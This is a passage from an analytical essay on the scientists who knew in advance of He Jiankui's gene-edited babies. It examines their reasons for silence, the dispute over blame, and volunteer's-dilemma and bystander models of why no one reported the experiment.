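Quake recalls that He Jiankui described the work to him at the meeting, and that he pressed his former student about the ethics approval. He Jiankui said that two hospitals had been involved but only one had approved the trial. Quake, who had long worried that He Jiankui cut corners, was unsettled and told him to resolve the problem. Back in China, He Jiankui reported that the hospital that had conducted the trial had signed to acknowledge the other hospital's approval. Quake replied, "Great news, thanks for the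 update."

Ferrell told The New Yorker that the procedures took place at a hospital in Guangzhou, whose administrators learned of them only after the birth, hurriedly recognised the approval from HarMoniCare in Shenzhen, and backdated the form. The Guangzhou hospital did not respond to the magazine. Approval after the birth could not correct the problem, because an ethics committee reviews a trial beforehand so that it can refuse. Marchione later reported for the Associated Press that He Jiankui had named four hospitals as sources of embryos or sites of pregnancy attempts, and that HarMoniCare was not one of them. Quake probably did not know all this in October, but he did know that work on patients had gone ahead at a hospital that had not approved it. A colleague at Stanford who admitted to this would have been in serious trouble.

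According to He Jiankui's notes, Quake congratulated him on making "something big", warned him that people would examine everything with a magnifying glass, and suggested winning over the hospital's director with the prospect of worldwide fame. Quake denies coaching him in this way and says the notes mischaracterise his involvement.

In late October Quake texted a second scientist, whom he called "extremely prominent" in the field: "First genome edited human baby — done! (in China, where else?)". When the scientist asked for the source, Quake said it was someone he knew well who had walked him through the data. Quake also passed on He Jiankui's request for secrecy, writing "mums the word for a few more weeks". They then spoke by phone. According to Quake, the scientist was not very surprised either, and suggested that He Jiankui present the work at the summit in Hong Kong.

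Hurlbut also saw He Jiankui around this time, and nobody had told him of a pregnancy. Hurlbut said he "strongly suspected" one, though He Jiankui did not mention it, according to an Associated Press report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Another gene-edited baby may be on the way, scientist says*.

The disagreements that autumn were mostly about timing. He Jiankui wanted to announce the birth around 20 November. In a text message that Cohen obtained, he said he had discussed the date with his wife and with "Zhang, a lab member, and 'Mayor Xie'". Cohen's punctuation makes it slightly unclear whether "Zhang" is John Zhang or a laboratory member with the same surname. Two people close to He Jiankui identified the mayor as Xie Bingwen, the district official who had reportedly backed the project from early on. If they are right, a local official knew of the births before the public did.

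The date alarmed Ferrell and the laboratory staff. Ferrell wrote to Quake that going public so soon could do lasting harm to He Jiankui's reputation and to the field, and that with the twins still in hospital there was "no positive imagery". At their request, Quake tried to persuade He Jiankui to wait for a journal to review the work. Quake suggested briefing important experts privately in Hong Kong, so that they would be more likely to comment favourably once the work was public. He Jiankui objected that if he waited six months, people would accuse him of hiding the baby.

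He Jiankui submitted a manuscript to Nature by about 19 November. Three people told MIT Technology Review that the journal's editors at first thought it worth sending to reviewers, so the editors also knew before the public did. They cancelled the review on 26 November, after the university had disowned the work. None of the conversations known from these weeks was about whether He Jiankui would transfer more embryos.

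### How the secret came out

Lovell-Badge (2019), one of the summit's organisers, recalls in *CRISPR babies* that about a month before the meeting several of them heard rumours that He Jiankui was trying to make children resistant to HIV and that a local ethics committee had approved it. The rumours match what He Jiankui had told Porteus, another organiser, in February, but Lovell-Badge does not say where they came from. The organisers were choosing extra speakers and invited He Jiankui because they thought it might be useful for him to hear the ethics and safety discussed. He accepted almost at once. The summary he sent Lovell-Badge before the meeting covered some of his preclinical data but left out the implanted embryos.

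Easton recounts in *'Aggressive but delicate' reporting produces gene-editing exclusive* that a source told Marchione of the Associated Press that a Chinese researcher had edited several embryos and implanted two in a woman. Easton describes three weeks of reporting after that, but an agency photograph of He Jiankui in a Shenzhen laboratory, printed with the account, is dated 10 October, more than six weeks before the agency published its story. The agency feared a hoax and would not publish until it had his data.

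Marchione told The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2019) that the tip came while she was working on another genetics story, and she declined to say more. The tip may have come from a confidant trying to expose He Jiankui. It is at least as likely that it was part of the publicity campaign, because Ferrell planned to give an exclusive to an Associated Press reporter he had worked with before. The story was to accompany a journal article a month or two after the summit. Ferrell also arranged Marchione's interviews. She asked the team not to share its findings with other reporters, so that the agency could investigate without pressure to publish early. That was sensible for a claim nobody could verify, but it also helped He Jiankui keep the secret.

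To check the science, the agency sent his manuscripts in strict confidence to at least three American researchers: George Church, Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute, and Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania. Musunuru was horrified, and he was sure the work was real. *Science or science fiction?*, from the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing, describes a meeting where he explained that a faker would have had no reason to invent such messy data. He spent Thanksgiving, 22 November, making excuses to relatives who wondered what was wrong with him, and was grateful when the story broke.

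The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of germline editing, later counted at least eight American scientists who had known "significantly ahead of time" and had not leaked the news. The count includes these three, which is a little unfair to Musunuru. He saw the paper only a few days before the summit, when the twins had already been born and he knew that a news agency was preparing to publish.

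Jennifer Doudna learned of the births on Thanksgiving too. He Jiankui sent her an email with the subject line "Babies Born" and a manuscript attached, and she thought at first that it was a joke. According to Greely, she phoned Anne-Marie Mazza, the National Academies official in charge of the summit, and then David Baltimore, the Nobel laureate who chaired the organising committee. They and Alta Charo spent the next few days discussing how to handle the news and how to tell the other organisers. Lovell-Badge heard on the afternoon of Sunday 25 November, a few hours before everybody else.

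Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review broke the story. He had gone to China in October to learn what its embryo-editing laboratories were planning, and perhaps to find a secret project to make a baby, if there was one. None of the Chinese scientists he spoke to expected an edited baby soon, he wrote in the magazine's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018). In November he found the registry entry of the 8th, which He Jiankui had posted without Ferrell's knowledge. The documents described a trial in which doctors would transfer edited embryos to women, and included genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks. Regalado sent the data to Fyodor Urnov, who confirmed what they meant. Reached by phone, He Jiankui declined to comment.

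MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) went online at about 8:15 a.m. on 26 November, Hong Kong time (25 November in the United States). Regalado did not yet know that any child had been born. The Associated Press published its account of the twins within about two and a half hours, because other reporters had begun calling He Jiankui and the AP could not expect to hold the story.

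No one has shown that a confidant of He Jiankui told Regalado the trial existed. Regalado found it in a public database, where it had been listed for two and a half weeks. He says he researched the story independently, and the registry documents are enough to account for everything important in his article. There are a few hints that someone who knew may have helped him. Lovell-Badge believed that Regalado had picked up rumours in China. Ferrell offered Regalado interviews, but He Jiankui did not mention any pregnancies to him. The article also quotes an unnamed "person who knows He" on Chinese attitudes to the common good, and Benjamin Hurlbut, whom one trade publication lists among He Jiankui's confidants, on the publicity campaign, but neither quotation reveals anything about the trial.

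### When the third pregnancy began

Answering questions at the summit on 28 November, He Jiankui said there was "another potential pregnancy", according to BuzzFeed News' *A Second Genetically Engineered Pregnancy Is Underway In China, A Scientist Claims*. Research Professional News described it as in the very early stages. Chinese state media confirmed the pregnancy in January 2019.

The best evidence for the date of the embryo transfer comes from William Hurlbut, who talked with He Jiankui every week after the summit. Hurlbut told Agence France-Presse, in an interview carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2019), that at the time of the summit the pregnancy was no more than four to six weeks along, too early for an ultrasound scan and detectable only by a chemical test. Doctors usually count from the woman's last period, about two weeks before fertilisation, and the embryos in this trial spent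 three to five days in the dish after fertilisation. On that count, the transfer took place between about 3 and 19 November. If Hurlbut was counting from fertilisation, it could have been as early as 20 October.

His only source was He Jiankui, and he described his own account as an impression. But a birth expected in August 2019 fits the same dates, as does the word "potential". The third pregnancy almost certainly began more than six months after the April emails, and probably after the twins were born.

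The second pregnancy began after Ferrell had asked for the transfers to stop, and possibly after Quake had heard about the second hospital. He Jiankui told the Associated Press that further attempts were on hold until he and other experts had assessed the safety of the first pregnancy. Another woman had already received an edited embryo when the agency published his statement.

The Center for Genetics and Society argued in early 2019 that the second woman's pregnancy might never have happened if someone had spoken up. The dates support this, since somebody with authority over He Jiankui or the hospitals could have prevented it by stopping the trial at any point in the six months after April. The Center also suggested that the twins' parents might have ended the pregnancy if they had learned early on that the procedure was unlike a vaccine and had not entirely worked. That is much more speculative,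 though if someone had raised the alarm in April, the parents could at least have received independent medical advice.

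## The reasons they gave for staying silent

After the births became public, reporters asked the people who had known why they had told nobody who could stop He Jiankui. Few of the sixty or so people on Ferrell's list have answered. Those who did, nearly all American, gave a few overlapping reasons. Most of these reasons were reasonable at first, but people kept relying on them after learning things that weakened them.

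### "He would not go through with it"

Quake told The New York Times that he "didn't think it was something he [He Jiankui] would seriously do". That was a fair guess in August 2016, because He Jiankui had studied flu vaccines in Quake's laboratory, was running a sequencing company, and had no record in embryo editing. Quake also expected an ethics committee to act as a check. If it turned his former student down, Quake said, "presumably he'd stop".

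By that test, the plan became serious in June 2017, when He Jiankui sent him the signed approval. Mello and Efcavitch said they did not expect He Jiankui to be able to carry it out, but the April 2018 email showed that he could.

Porteus believed that He Jiankui had been serious and that he had talked him out of the plan. Porteus had little evidence that he had succeeded, since He Jiankui had sat through the scolding in silence and promised nothing. "I didn't hear from him and assumed he would not proceed," Porteus told the Associated Press. But He Jiankui had an obvious reason not to write again, whatever he decided to do, because Porteus had just shouted at him. Porteus also knew that He Jiankui was talking to William Hurlbut, and assumed that Hurlbut was discouraging him too. Hurlbut was, but he didn't know about the trial. Porteus could easily have emailed a month later to ask what had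 become of the plan, though He Jiankui might have lied in reply.

DeWitt had also argued against the plan, but after He Jiankui wrote to him that he was enrolling patients, DeWitt could not have thought he had talked him out of it.

### "An ethics committee had approved it"

Quake relied on the claimed ethics approval most. He recalled thinking, when the approval document arrived, that "it's their responsibility to manage this". Even Porteus, who considered the plan indefensible, gave the claimed approval some weight. He told Xconomy that his reaction was "OK, you have some IRB review, they signed off".

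Alta Charo, who co-chaired the National Academies committee, gave the best defence of this attitude. She told The New York Times that scientists who advise a rogue experimenter to follow ethical and research standards are not necessarily complicit, because they may be hoping that institutions will step in. Someone with no authority over a project can at least steer it towards people who do. In the United States the advice would have worked, because no review board could lawfully have allowed the trial.

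The ethics approval was reassuring only if the committee was real and independent, and there is no sign that any of the Americans checked. Quake said that He Jiankui's "institution is regulating the human subject stuff". But the approval document came from a hospital, and He Jiankui's institution was a university, which later said it had been unaware of the project. Porteus had less excuse for being reassured, because he had helped write the conditions for such a trial and could see that this one did not come close to meeting them, so even a genuine approval was a reason to worry about the committee.

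Quake had also advised He Jiankui that the editing should meet a serious medical need, and Quake told the newspaper he believed there was no scientific consensus that editing CCR5 failed to do so. But Mello, who was also not a fertility specialist, told He Jiankui in a single email that there was no such need.

In the same interview, Quake said he would have been "very aggressive about telling people" if there had been "any hint of misconduct". The unapproved second hospital seems like a clear hint, but Quake accepted a signature obtained after the birth as settling the matter.

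### "It was confidential"

He Jiankui asked Quake, DeWitt and Mello to keep his news to themselves. Porteus defends the custom of honoring such requests. He told Xconomy that scientists have to "trust other people on the other side of the table" and will "have lost a lot" if they lose that trust.

Greely (2019), in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, explains that confidentiality lets researchers show unfinished work to competent critics without a rival scooping them. People who review manuscripts and grant applications usually promise secrecy and may have to destroy their copies. Someone who reports a colleague will almost certainly lose that colleague and perhaps others, who may see them as a snitch, and could face a libel suit even if they reported in good faith.

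Chen and colleagues accept most of this, and add that exposing private correspondence could make scientists less frank with one another. But they treat the right to confidence as *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless something weightier overrides it. They also note that the law gives scientists' correspondence no general protection like that for what patients tell doctors. Presumably nobody thinks the custom of confidentiality covers clear proof of research fraud, and they consider the implanting of edited embryos in 2018 an equally strong reason to set it aside.

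The purpose of the confidentiality custom also suggests that it did not rule out telling the authorities, since a letter to a health ministry would not have helped any competitor publish first. Quake did not treat his own promise as absolute, because he told two other experts about the plans. As far as is known, neither had any authority over the trial.

### "There was nowhere to report it"

Porteus said he did not know where to report the plans of a scientist in China, and others said much the same. Quake spoke of the "mythical science police", and Charo agreed that it was unclear how anyone would have raised concerns.

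Greely takes this reason more seriously than the others. Within a single university, he writes, telling a department chair, a dean or the vice president for research might be enough. But he asks how a professor at Stanford was supposed to approach someone at the Southern University of Science and Technology. He thinks telling people to be brave doesn't help unless they are also told where to take their concerns.

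Natalie Kofler, who founded a programme on the responsible use of environmental gene technologies, was less patient. She wrote in Nature in February 2019 that anyone with enough knowledge and concern could have posted on a blog, or gone to a dean, the US National Institutes of Health or a scientific society such as the Association for Responsible Research and Innovation in Genome Editing. A dean or university president could have written to a counterpart with the power to close the laboratory in Shenzhen, though none of those she listed could have closed it themselves. The president of He Jiankui's university used the same route in the other direction after the scandal, writing to the president of Stanford to complain about Quake.

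There was no office to report to in early 2018, but Porteus could have called colleagues such as Pei Duanqing in Guangzhou. He and Pei had been fellow authors on the National Academies report, and both had attended the Berkeley workshop. Porteus evidently thought that senior Chinese colleagues could help, but he left it to He Jiankui, who had the least reason of anyone to contact them. If the later accounts of Pei's anger are right, Pei would have listened. It is unknown whether he would have told anyone else, since there is no public record that he did so when he heard of the pregnancy himself.

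### "Staying close might restrain him"

William Hurlbut told Cohen that he had been "building a relationship that might preempt foolish behavior" and was trying to slow He Jiankui down. If he had reported the plans, he would have lost any such influence. Hurlbut saw He as a nice person who needed guidance, and thought that American universities train foreign postdocs without teaching them the ethics of their work.

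Hurlbut says he knew only of a long-term goal with no date, so trying to restrain He Jiankui through talks was sensible. It failed because He Jiankui withheld the one fact that would have changed Hurlbut's approach, and Hurlbut could not tell whether the talks were working. The two remained friends after the scandal. In an email to Hurlbut in January 2019, after the births, He Jiankui admitted that he had "pushed too quickly" into a clinical study without open dialogue with regulators, other scientists and the public.

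### "Other experts were not alarmed"

Quake believes the horror scientists expressed after the announcement did not match how calmly the two experts he had told reacted. He described the second expert's attitude as "like the inevitable has happened".

The comparison is fair, and it also reflects badly on the two experts. But it doesn't explain why Quake stayed silent for the first twenty months or so that he knew of the plan, before he forwarded the pregnancy email. His message to the first expert was also reassuring enough about ethics approval to invite a calm reply. Nothing in either man's account suggests that Quake discussed the plan with Porteus, a gene-editing specialist at the same university who had berated He Jiankui about it two months earlier.

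### Business and professional ties

Critics have asked whether money or loyalty contributed to the scientists' silence. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, an article on the politics of genome editing, lists He Jiankui's financial connections and his support from individual scientists among the details of the case that remain unclear.

Quake, Efcavitch, Mello and Lombardi all had dealings with Direct Genomics, and Deem told the Associated Press that he held "a small stake" in both of He Jiankui's companies. Any link to embryo editing could have hurt Direct Genomics, so anyone who wanted the company to succeed had some reason not to want a scandal.

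No one has produced evidence that any of them kept quiet for that reason. Porteus, DeWitt and William Hurlbut also kept quiet, and they had no known connection with the company. Stanford's review found that Quake had no financial tie to the embryo research.

Personal loyalty is a more plausible reason, if only because it shows in the letters. Quake saw his role as that of a mentor. Even Mello, when he told He Jiankui that he was endangering a child, apologised for not being more supportive and added "I know you mean well", according to Choi and Marchione. When Mello left the advisory board in December, he repeated his disapproval of the project but said he was resigning because a company led by He Jiankui could no longer be effective.

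### What Porteus thinks he could have done

Porteus has examined his conduct more openly than the other confidants have. He told the Associated Press, "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," and in the Xconomy interview he went through what he could have done.

He would start by calling other people He Jiankui might have spoken to, so that they could decide together what to do. This was the easiest option and perhaps the most useful. He Jiankui had told each of his American contacts something different, and on a single conference call they would have learned that a trial was under way and that he was misleading some of them. The call would barely have broken a confidence, since everyone on it already knew part of the secret.

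He also wishes he had asked a senior figure who had led academies and study commissions for advice, without revealing who was involved. He knew one such figure, David Baltimore, very well, having been his postdoc at Caltech. Baltimore chaired the Hong Kong summit and had helped organise the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the risks of recombinant DNA.

Porteus's remaining options were to call reporters and let them investigate, to go public himself ("shout it from the mountains"), or to contact people in China directly. Going public would have been reckless in February 2018, because Porteus had only one conversation and no documents as evidence, and He Jiankui could have denied it. A reporter could have checked the story first, but that would have taken time. The Associated Press later spent weeks on a much better tip. Telling someone in China was the only option that would have directly reached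 people with power over the trial. George Church doubts that they needed to be told. Church told Cohen that a state with the world's best surveillance must have been "totally aware" of the work. But Church offered no direct evidence, and the provincial investigators reported that He Jiankui had evaded supervision.

Porteus isn't sure Baltimore is right that anyone who hears of such a plan should tell someone, but he says of his own conduct, "I needed to do more."

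### The doctor's duty to break a confidence

Porteus, a paediatrician, compared his position with a doctor's. Doctors keep patients' secrets, he said, but must speak up when a patient plans to hurt himself or someone else. He Jiankui's plan, he said, was perhaps so egregious that the same exception applied.

He did not name a case, but the best-known American one is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers picked Poddar up, found him rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take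 the matter further. No one warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

Her parents sued. The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, this can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the majority wrote. Judge William Clark dissented, arguing that patients who cannot count on secrecy will avoid treatment or hold back in it, which could leave the public less safe. Porteus's worry about losing trust between scientists is much the same.

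The ruling would not have legally bound Porteus. It rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and American common law does not generally require people to protect strangers. It also concerns violence, and Porteus could not have warned the couples because he did not know who they were. The ruling is stronger as a moral comparison. The law protects a patient's secrets, but even that protection gives way to a serious danger. Secrecy among scientists is only a custom, so it should give way more easily.

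The case also resembles Porteus's situation. The police released Poddar because he seemed rational and gave his word, and Porteus let the matter drop because he was met with silence.

### The quarrel over blame

Baltimore was the first to criticize the scientific community, minutes after He Jiankui finished speaking in Hong Kong. There had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community", he said, because of a lack of transparency (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, was more direct about the individuals who had kept quiet. They had an ethical responsibility, though not a legal one, he told the Associated Press, and their silence "doesn't seem like a scientist taking responsibility". Leigh Turner, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, saw "multiple lost opportunities" and a wider culture of silence. Kofler argued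 that science teaches its members to prize independence, ambition and objectivity, and neglects the compassion that would have made people think of the twins as children whose health was at stake.

Chen and colleagues turned these complaints into an argument. They considered the duty of easy rescue, the principle that you should prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice. They decided it did not apply, because an informer's reputation could suffer badly. They relied instead on professional codes, which require scientists to report suspected misconduct even if doing so harms them. *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses* justifies such a duty on the grounds that scientists depend on public trust and public money.

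Chen and colleagues argued that the confidants were complicit to a degree. They drew on the philosophers Chiara Lepore and Robert Goodin, who argue that doing nothing counts as a cause when a person has a duty to act, as with a lifeguard who watches a child drown. They added that speaking up would "almost certainly" have ended the experiment, since publicity did end it in November 2018. They also said that complicity comes in degrees, and that most of the confidants did not share He Jiankui's purpose.

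The publicity of November 2018 is poor evidence of what a private warning about a plan would have done, because it involved two living babies, an international summit and the world's press. The paper also gives up the duty of easy rescue too quickly. Denouncing He Jiankui in public would have demanded a lot of a scientist, but asking Baltimore a hypothetical question would not.

The scientists' strongest defence is that critics are holding them to a duty nobody had defined. Greely asks whether scientists should have to report only what is illegal or also what is merely unethical, and whether they need proof or only reasonable suspicion. He also considers the burden on whoever would have to separate honest reports from those of jealous rivals. Charo said in an Associated Press report carried by Medical Xpress (2018) that some existing rules should have prevented the work. This also helps the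 defence because, if she is right, the people responsible for enforcing those rules failed before any American professor did.

In his article, Greely named seven men who had hints or direct knowledge (Porteus, Quake, DeWitt, Mello, Deem and the two Hurlbuts) and wrote that he thought they should have disclosed it. He also wrote that none of them had told anyone, but Quake had told his two experts. But when Stanford cleared its three researchers that April, Greely tweeted that he didn't think they had done "anything wrong", though he wished each "had done something more" and wished science had set up a framework to encourage it. Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement* quotes the tweet.

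The two positions are compatible, because a person can break no rule and still do less than they could have. The defence is strongest for William Hurlbut, who by his own account never heard of a trial. It is weaker for Porteus, who did not check that he had succeeded. It is weakest for those who knew that patients were already involved, which includes everyone who received the April email and, from September 2017, DeWitt, although he had far less standing to protect him than Quake or Mello.

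### "He had an awful lot of company"

Benjamin Hurlbut, William's son, disputes the premise of this quarrel and believes that scientific leaders contributed to what happened. He told Cohen that the idea of a community that merely "failed to see the rogue among the responsible" is convenient for those leaders, because it puts them on the right side of history and keeps them from learning anything.

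Hurlbut (2021), in *Decoding the CRISPR-baby stories*, argues that He Jiankui took his plans from stories scientists tell about how science advances and how its heroes are made. Hurlbut describes a senior American scientist's remark at the Berkeley workshop as one of the moments that shaped He Jiankui. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*, note that He Jiankui claimed leading American and British scientists had influenced him.

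According to *The Transformative, Alarming Power of Gene Editing*, Church often put CCR5 on a list of genes that could have a large effect if altered, along with genes for leaner muscles and stronger bones. Church told Cohen that He Jiankui "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'". Even after the births, the summit organisers declared that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials of germline editing. Greely complained that their statement left out the need for society's consent.

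The National Academies committee rejects the charge. Its members say that He Jiankui ignored the strict criteria in their report and that they had asked for government regulation as well as self-regulation. Begley reports that Richard Hynes, who co-chaired the committee, was shocked to hear He Jiankui cite the report. Hynes concedes that self-regulation did not work "in this case" but still considers it an important addition to the law. *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, by the two summit chairmen, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, also acknowledges that the statement of the first summit, in 2015, "had failed to stop a rogue scientist". The two are reluctant to credit such statements with the apparent absence of further attempts.

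Benjamin Hurlbut has a personal connection to the case, since his father was a confidant of He Jiankui and Greely counts Benjamin as another. His account explains well why He expected applause. It also helps explain why Quake's two experts were calm, because people who have long considered edited babies inevitable may see the first ones as early rather than forbidden. It explains less well why those who objected stayed silent. Porteus belonged to the group that Hurlbut criticises, yet he was the angriest of the Americans.

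### What an alarm could have prevented

In August 2016, only Quake is known to have heard the plan. Stopping it then would have prevented everything that followed, but Quake had very little to report. He Jiankui had not yet applied to a hospital or recruited anyone, and wanting to edit a baby broke no rule. A university that received a complaint would probably have asked He Jiankui, who could have said he was doing laboratory research. Quietly telling specialists might have achieved more. Doudna invited He Jiankui to Berkeley five months later without knowing what he intended, and specialists who knew could have questioned him there, though this might also have taught him to confide in nobody.

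Early 2018 was the best time to raise an alarm. DeWitt and Porteus had much more to report than Quake did in 2016, and several weeks remained between Porteus's meeting and the transfer of the twins' embryos, which Greely puts in late March or early April. Someone could have asked the HarMoniCare hospital whether its committee had approved the trial. The hospital later said the committee had never met to consider it. It might have said the same in February, although the question might have gone to Lin Zhitong, the committee's chairman and a former director of Direct Genomics. When the news broke in November, the Chinese government ordered a halt within days. A private warning would have brought a slower response, and local officials might have preferred to suppress it. Still, this was the last point at which an alarm could have prevented the twins' births without asking anything of their mother.

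By April 2018 the evidence was far better, because He Jiankui had confirmed the pregnancy in writing. But it was now up to the twins' mother whether to continue the pregnancy. Publicity could have hurt her by exposing her husband's HIV infection and drawing reporters to her home. A confidential report to the health authorities carried less of that risk. It could have brought her doctors who did not work for He Jiankui, preserved the laboratory's records and stopped further embryo transfers, including the one that led to the third child's birth.

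## Why many people knowing did not produce one report

If sixty people know of a plan, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it to someone who could stop it, the chance of at least one report is about 95 percent. Each person stays silent with probability 0.95, so all sixty stay silent with probability 0.95^60, or about 0.05.

Ferrell counted about sixty people who knew or suspected, yet no report from any of them to an authority has come to light.

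### When one belief silences everyone

The calculation depends heavily on the confidants deciding independently whether to report. That is doubtful because several of them had heard the same potentially reassuring claim that a hospital ethics committee had approved the trial.

Suppose this claim convinces either everyone or no one. There is an 80 percent chance that it convinces all sixty, in which case nobody reports, and a 20 percent chance that it convinces none of them, in which case each has a 25 percent chance of reporting. Each person is as likely to report as before, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. But the chance of at least one report is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.75^60), which is 20 percent instead of 95. With ten confidants it would be 19 percent, and adding more could not raise it above 20.

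Not everybody heard of the approval. Quake, DeWitt and Porteus did, while Lombardi and Efcavitch have not mentioned it. If fifty of the sixty had stayed silent because of it and the other ten had each had a 5 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.95^10, about 40 percent. But the Americans also had no obvious place to report a scientist in China, which could have deterred even those whom the approval had not reassured.

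### The volunteer's dilemma

People may also stay silent because each hopes that somebody else will act. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) proposed a game to explain how responsibility gets lost in a group. If at least one of n players reports, everyone receives a benefit b, but each person who reports loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody reports, nobody gets anything.

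The group does best if exactly one person reports. Any of the n people could be the one, but Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually cannot settle on who it will be without coordination. People who cannot talk to each other are all in the same position, so the natural solution is for each to report with the same probability p. Game theorists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium, "mixed" because each person leaves the choice to chance and an "equilibrium" because nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

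To find p, compare the two options. Reporting yields b − c for certain. Staying silent yields b only if at least one of the other n − 1 people reports, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1). A player will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b, so each person stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). Raising that to the power n gives the chance that all of them do:

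P(nobody reports) = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the harm to the person who reports is one fifth as large as the benefit of a report (c/b = 0.2), then with two people, each reports with probability 80 percent, and nobody reports in 0.2^2, or 4 percent, of cases. With sixty people, each reports with probability 2.7 percent, and nobody reports in 0.2^(60/59), or about 19 percent, of cases, which is almost five times as often.

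Even so, a group of sixty produces a report four times out of five. For silence to be 90 percent likely in a group that size, a confidant's loss from reporting (c) would have to be about 90 percent of his benefit from a report (b). That is possible, because b counts only what the confidant gains or cares about, and most of the good from stopping the trial would have gone to the couples and their future children. If c exceeds b, silence is the better choice whatever the others do, and group size no longer matters.

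The case breaks several of the game's assumptions, above all that players know how many others there are. Most of the confidants did not know who else knew. In Diekmann's game, someone who believes he is the only one would report, because he cannot leave the job to others and b − c is greater than zero. *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2020) analyses a version in which players know their own costs but not the size of the group. It proves that people volunteer more in this version than when the group's size is known and equal to the average, roughly because the possibility of being nearly alone outweighs the possibility of being in a larger group. On this analysis, the confidants' ignorance of one another should have made a report more likely.

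In the game, everyone also decides once and at the same moment, whereas the confidants learned of the plans at different times over more than two years and could always wait. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to pay for a benefit to all. About 84 percent of the groups succeeded, roughly two thirds of them at the last moment. Waiting worked fairly well there because everyone knew the deadline. The confidants did not know when He Jiankui would transfer an embryo, and some of them thought he had not started when he had.

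Finally, a report in the game always works. If it might fail and c/b = 0.2, someone who thinks it has less than a one-in-five chance of achieving anything does better to stay silent, even if he is the only one who knows. An American with nobody obvious to call in Shenzhen could reasonably have put the chance that low.

### What bystanders do

The best-known evidence on group silence comes from an experiment on students in New York, prompted by the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964. Newspapers had reported that 38 neighbours watched and did nothing, though later researchers found no evidence for this. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each student alone in a room to discuss college life over an intercom with other voices, all of them recordings. One recorded speaker, who had earlier mentioned being prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and beg for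 help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so students could not tell what anyone else was doing.

| Other witnesses the student believed in | Students | Reported before the voice cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Individuals clearly held back when they thought others were listening. Darley and Latané estimated the victim's chance of getting help from anyone with the same formula as the sixty-person calculation. If five witnesses each have a 31 percent chance of reporting, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84 percent, almost exactly the figure for a lone witness. The main harm was delay. At 45 seconds into the seizure, there was about an even chance that a lone witness had helped, but no chance that anyone in the hypothetical group of five had.

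Like these students, the confidants could not see how others were reacting. But the students knew exactly how many others there were, and an assistant sat at the end of the corridor, so they had to walk only a few steps to make a report. Even so, 18 of 65 ticked "I didn't know what to do" on a questionnaire afterwards. William Hurlbut said much the same of the confidants, telling Cohen that they should all openly admit that "people weren't clear what to do".

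None of the confidants has said in a published interview that he was relying on another to report. This is only weak evidence against the bystander explanation, because the students in the larger groups said that the presence of others had not affected them, but the results show that it had.

Outside the laboratory, someone in a group of bystanders usually does help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, and on average nearly four of the roughly sixteen present did. Each additional bystander raised the odds of someone helping by about 10 percent.

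Philpot and colleagues counted calming gestures and consoling the victim as intervention, along with pulling an attacker away. By that broad standard, several confidants also intervened. Porteus berated He Jiankui for at least half an hour, and Mello told him in writing that he was endangering a child. A private objection like these can end a street fight, and everyone there can see whether it has, but Porteus could not see whether work in the Shenzhen laboratory had stopped.

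Experiments with money also suggest that it is unusual for sixty people to all stay silent. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the volunteer's dilemma once. Each player received 10 euros if anyone in the group volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. Among groups of three, 67 percent had a volunteer when the cost was 5 euros and 41 percent when it was 8. Every group of fifteen or more had one, although there were only two groups of 39 and two of about a hundred. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) also found that groups with no volunteer became rarer as group size increased, contrary to the equilibrium formula. They attribute this to random variation in how people choose, which means that someone in a large enough group will volunteer even when it is against their financial interest.

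People's expectations of others also matter. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (2025), Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter asked more than 2,000 online workers to rate an extra round of comments for hate speech, which would earn their whole team a bonus. Between 51 and 55 percent agreed, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers who thought a teammate would volunteer were more likely to volunteer, which is the opposite of free-riding. If confidants were like these workers, then hearing that other experts were calm, as Quake did twice, would have made them less inclined to act.

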